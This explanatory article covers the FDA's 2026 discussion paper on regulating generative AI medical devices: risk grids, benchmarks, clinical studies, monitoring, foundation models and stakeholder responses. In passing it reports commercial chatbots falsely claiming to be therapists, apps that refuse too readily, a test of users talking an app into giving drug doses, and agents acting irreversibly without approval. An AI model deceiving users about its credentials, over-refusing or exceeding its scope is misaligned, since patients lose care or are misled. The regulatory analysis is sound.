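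The intended use can also be hard to define. The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) gives the example of a model trained to identify tumor tissue on a biopsy image, which might work on several kinds of tissue and image. The maker could label it for one kind, but a pathologist could still try it on the others. The FDA warns that it may struggle to classify a device or decide which requirements apply if the intended use has no clear limits.

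### Has the FDA authorized a generative AI device?

By September 2026 the FDA had not authorized any, a spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services told MedTech Dive. But in December 2025 it cleared UpDoc, a diabetes app that its maker bills as the first FDA-cleared medical software to use "patient-facing large language models," according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*. Patients discuss their insulin with the language model by voice or text, while a clinician sets the treatment plan and a fixed algorithm calculates the dose.

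Both statements could be right. The FDA's 2024 definition covers only devices in which generative AI is integral to the output or functionality, and the agency may have decided that UpDoc falls outside it. But one could equally argue that conversation is integral to an app that patients talk to.

The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc doesn't mention a language model and lists clinical studies as "not applicable." The FDA relied on software documentation and usability studies with patients and clinicians. That makes sense for the dose calculation, because the same inputs always give the same dose. But the language model could record a blood sugar reading of 250 as 150 during the conversation, and even a correct algorithm would then calculate the dose from the wrong number. The public summary gives no error rate for this step.

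MedTech Dive reports that the FDA has granted breakthrough designation, a status for promising devices, to tools that interpret chest X-rays and draft radiology reports. The TEMPO pilot program lets some companies collect data from actual use without premarket authorization. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioral therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent.

### What the advisory committee said

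The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee first met in November 2024 to discuss generative AI. Its members agreed that it may be important for patients and clinicians to know when they are using a generative AI device, MedTech Dive reported. A patient advocate told the committee that about 91% of patients in a recent survey wanted to know when AI was used in their care.

The meeting did not settle whether the FDA needed a new approach. AdvaMed, which lobbies for device makers, argued afterward that the agency's existing tools were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted updated routes to market (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*).

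In November 2025 the committee discussed digital mental health devices. Experts were concerned about people seeking support from unregulated chatbots. William Agnew, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, said that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists, and that nearly a quarter of language model users in one study had used a model for mental health.

The discussion paper followed nine months later. In it, the FDA asks 26 questions but proposes no policy and sets no expectations for the evidence in future applications. The agency plans to draft guidance in fiscal 2027, but Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that a formal policy could take years, as it did after a similar paper on AI in 2019.

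### Two axes of risk

The FDA suggests placing each software function on a grid. The horizontal axis shows what the function does and how independently. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four positions along it:

- information that doesn't direct action, such as a score for the risk of a future heart problem
- information that directs action, such as strong advice to seek emergency care
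- action under a health professional's supervision
- fully autonomous action.

The vertical axis shows how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe.

An app might talk with adults about chest pain and tell them whether to go to an emergency department. It would belong at the second position on the horizontal axis, because it tells the user what to do but doesn't act itself. It would be near the top of the vertical axis, because a person having a heart attack might stay at home on its advice. Software that prescribed antibiotics by itself for confirmed strep throat would be further right but lower, and the grid doesn't show which of the two needs more evidence.

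Adding "talk to your doctor" to the app's advice wouldn't move it to a lower-risk position. The FDA is also considering whether to judge whole conversations, since a chat that begins with general facts may end with instructions. It may treat advice to patients as riskier than the same advice to clinicians, who are better able to recognize a mistake. Missed emergencies and unnecessary referrals both count as errors. An app that sent every user to the hospital would miss no heart attacks, but it would fill emergency departments with people who didn't need to be there.

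Covington points out that the FDA doesn't explain which functions count as devices, how much evidence each part of the grid requires, or how the grid relates to Classes I, II and III.

### From intended use to a list of tasks

The FDA's "competency-based approach" to evidence before sale borrows from the way doctors qualify. No licensing exam covers every patient a doctor will meet, so examiners test a sample of knowledge and skills, and senior doctors then supervise the new doctor's work. The FDA's approach has two parts, benchmarking and clinical confirmation. The maker would test the finished product, including its instructions, safeguards and user interface. Results for the underlying general-purpose model, called the foundation model, would not be enough.

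Benchmarking means running standardized tests on a device without treating patients. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists the ten elements the FDA proposes. Each maker would test the ones that suit its device's intended use and risk. The last column below applies the elements to the hypothetical chest-pain app.

| Group | Element | Possible test for the app |
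|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognizing emergencies | How many messages pass before it advises calling an ambulance |
| Safety | Staying within its scope | Whether a user can talk it into recommending drug doses |
| Safety | Expressing uncertainty | Whether it sounds sure when the symptoms fit several causes |
| Clinical proficiency | Knowledge | Whether its advice follows current guidelines |
| Clinical proficiency | Gathering information | Whether it asks if the pain has spread to the arm or jaw |
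| Clinical proficiency | Handling numbers | Whether it questions an impossible heart rate |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Whether people who read poorly understand the advice |
| Generalizability | Robustness | Whether its advice changes when the user rewords the question |
| Generalizability | Subgroups | Whether it works as well for users with different dialects |
| Agents | Planning and using tools | None, unless the app can act, for instance by calling the ambulance itself |

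The list of tasks can only be as precise as the intended use. An app "for questions about health" would need tests on almost everything in medicine, while the chest-pain app needs far fewer, provided it refuses other requests. Software that refuses too readily would also fail, so a maker couldn't pass by having it decline most questions.

Published benchmarks have known faults. The model may have seen the questions in training, the test may have become so easy that good and poor products score alike, or the cases may not resemble real patients. The FDA asks whether independent organizations could maintain hidden test sets, as the WHO suggested in 2023 for other medical AI.

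The graders should be independent of both the device maker and the model's developer. The FDA would apply the same rule if the grader were itself a language model, which would make it practical to score thousands of answers. But such a grader makes mistakes that need correcting. Suppose 2% of the app's answers are dangerous, and the grader catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the safe ones. It will report that 6.7% are dangerous. If clinicians check a sample to measure the grader's errors, the maker can recover the real figure:

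true rate = (reported rate − false-flag rate) / (detection rate − false-flag rate) = (6.7% − 5%) / (90% − 5%) = 2%.

The result is sensitive to the clinicians' sample. If they put the false-flag rate at 6% instead of 5%, the estimate drops to 0.8%.

### Confirming performance with patients

Benchmarks can't show everything that happens in a clinic or at home, so the FDA adds clinical confirmation. It describes five approaches, from the least rigorous to the most:

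1. The maker runs the device on inputs from past patients.
2. The maker runs a silent study on live cases, which the FDA calls shadow deployment.
3. Trained actors play patients.
4. Clinicians judge the device's output on real cases.
5. Investigators run a prospective study, which may be a randomized trial.

The FDA says a prospective study may not be necessary in every case. But the two cheapest approaches, testing on recordings and shadow deployment, have a limitation for conversational software that they don't have for software that reads scans, because what a patient says next depends on what the software asks. A recording of a nurse's phone call contains only answers to the nurse's questions, so it can't show how the patient would have answered the chest-pain app's questions. Shadow deployment has the same limitation because the app can process the call but can't question the patient.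 To test the whole exchange, the maker needs someone to talk to the app.

The choice of comparator is also open. For outputs with no single right answer, the FDA suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians, or with a typical clinician. The two comparisons can lead to different conclusions. If typical clinicians agree with the panel in 85% of cases and the app agrees in 87%, the app does better than typical clinicians, but the panel would still disagree with it in about one case in eight.

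The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the FDA also asks about comparing devices with the care patients would otherwise get, including no care. The chest-pain app would meet that standard more easily in a town without a doctor than in a city where patients can call a nurse at any time of night.

### Do benchmark scores predict results with real users?

A randomized study of 1,298 people in the United Kingdom suggests that language models can be a poor guide for members of the public seeking medical advice. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave participants written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some participants used one of three language models, and a control group used any source they liked.

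| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | Less than 34.5% |
| Chose the right level of care | 56.3% | Less than 44.2% |

Participants who used a model did no better than the control group. Some left out important details when they described the scenario, and some didn't adopt a correct suggestion from the model. Neither standard medical benchmarks nor conversations with simulated patients predicted these failures. The FDA is considering using virtual patients to automate some of the testing, and this finding casts doubt on that approach.

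The participants were acting out scenarios, and someone with real chest pain might describe it more fully. The models also date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at prompting users for missing details. A maker that claims this improvement for its own product would need a study with users to prove it.

### Monitoring in exchange for less evidence before sale

The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before sale if the maker monitored it closely afterward. It describes three ways to monitor a device. The maker could repeat the benchmarks on a schedule and after any important change, and could watch for drift, a gradual change in performance. Independent clinicians could review samples of real conversations.

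Innolitics, which helps companies bring devices to market, strongly supports requiring less evidence before sale in exchange for more monitoring afterward. It argues that a study before sale tests one version on one group of patients and can bankrupt a small company before it earns anything, while monitoring catches failures nobody predicted. This is a good argument for monitoring generative AI, because the product may change after the study ends, but a weaker one for doing less testing before sale, because monitoring finds a failure only after patients have been exposed to it.

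Monitoring is also slow to find rare errors. If clinicians review *n* conversations and find no dangerous advice, the upper 95% confidence limit for the true rate is about 3/*n*. After 300 clean conversations, the rate could still be as high as 1%, or 1,000 conversations a month for an app that handles 100,000. Clinicians would have to read about 30,000 conversations without finding any dangerous advice to rule out a rate above one in 10,000. Relying on monitoring is therefore easiest to defend for software whose errors do limited harm.

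The FDA might not follow through. Lenz (2026) notes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that earlier FDA guidance already allowed data collected after sale to fill some gaps in the evidence, but that the agency has been reluctant to accept this in practice.

### Foundation models and agents

Many makers will build their devices on another company's foundation model. If that company updates the model, the device may behave differently from the one the FDA reviewed, even though its maker changed nothing. The FDA asks how makers should detect such updates, and Covington mentions contracts and technical controls. A predetermined change control plan could cover some updates and require each new version to pass the original benchmarks.

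The FDA also suggests a voluntary "Foundation Model Device Master File." A model developer would give the agency confidential information about the model's design, training data, known failures in health care and plans for updates. Device makers could then refer to the file with the developer's permission. A lawyer interviewed by MedTech Dive compared this to how a supplier can tell the FDA what its drug capsules contain without telling the drug company. The file would not authorize the model for any medical use (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026), and each maker would still have to show that its own device was safe and effective.

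The FDA acknowledges that developers have little incentive to disclose this information. A developer with few medical customers may see no reason to file, and the device maker would then know little about the model beyond how the finished product performs in tests.

AI agents plan and carry out several steps, such as ordering a blood test and then changing a prescription, often using other software. Small error rates add up over a long task. If an agent gets each of ten steps right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, it completes the whole task correctly about 90% of the time. The FDA would test whether an agent detects when a tool fails and whether it stops for human approval before doing something irreversible.

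### How industry, clinicians and lawyers responded

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Companies mostly worry about how the agency would use its grid. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports using the grid's two axes to decide how much evidence a device needs, but opposes using them to determine its class or route to market. It asks for objective criteria and worked examples, because two makers could otherwise place similar products differently. It also warns that sharp boundaries would encourage makers to design around them instead of reducing the risk.

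The Chamber rejects the term "competency," which it thinks implies a general, human-like ability. It prefers to test specific tasks, such as gathering information and recognizing when a patient needs urgent care. Those tasks are close to the FDA's ten elements, so the disagreement is partly about wording. But the comparison with medical training has a weakness, because a language model can pass a medical exam and then fail on a simple case that a user describes badly. An exam can sample a doctor's knowledge because a person who answers hard questions correctly can usually handle easier ones, and has also spent years treating patients under supervision.

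Lenz objects instead that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially verification and validation, which device makers already do, and she isn't sure the new names help. She also notes that the FDA doesn't discuss how makers should write the design requirements from which they derive their pass marks. Writing those requirements may be the hardest part for a device with an open-ended use.

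Clinicians are more concerned about who is responsible when something goes wrong. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups want the FDA to hold developers accountable for safety and performance because developers are best equipped to evaluate their own products. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should ensure their products keep working but that hospitals should vet them too. Developers and hospitals will probably have to share this work, since a developer can rerun benchmarks but often can't see what happened to the patient.

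The lawyers' main doubt is whether the FDA has enough authority. Lenz thinks the ideas for testing before sale fit existing processes, but those for monitoring may require new authority. Current quality rules call for retesting when a maker changes the design, but a generative model's performance can drift without a design change. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) also treats the need for legislation as an open question. If Congress had to act, the FDA could not safely accept less evidence before sale until it had the power to enforce monitoring.

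### General-purpose chatbots and the WHO's guidance

Some patient advocates think the FDA is looking at too few products. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that he wants more oversight of chatbots and AI companions whether or not companies market them for health. The discussion paper covers only medical devices. A general chatbot isn't a device if its maker doesn't intend it for medical use, even if it uses the same model as the chest-pain app and gives the same advice.

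The WHO's *Guidance on large multi-modal models* (2024) is broader in scope. It deals with models that accept one or more kinds of input, such as text and images, and can produce output of other kinds. It covers patients' own use of these models as well as diagnosis, office work, education and research. It advises developers to design models for well-defined tasks and make them accurate and reliable enough for those tasks. This is close to the FDA's insistence on a clear intended use, although developers of general chatbots can hardly follow the advice.

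The WHO also recommends that governments, where resources permit, assign an agency to assess and approve models and applications intended for health care. When developers deploy a model on a large scale, the WHO says governments should require independent audits after release and publish the results by type of user, such as by age, race or disability. The WHO wants these audits in addition to an assessment before use, whereas the FDA asks whether monitoring could make up for a less extensive assessment.

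The WHO's guidance on generative AI, like its other advice, is not binding. Countries with too few staff to review ordinary medical software will struggle to audit a general-purpose model. They could use audits published elsewhere, but a model that gives safe advice in English may not do so in Swahili, and a health ministry would need local users to check.
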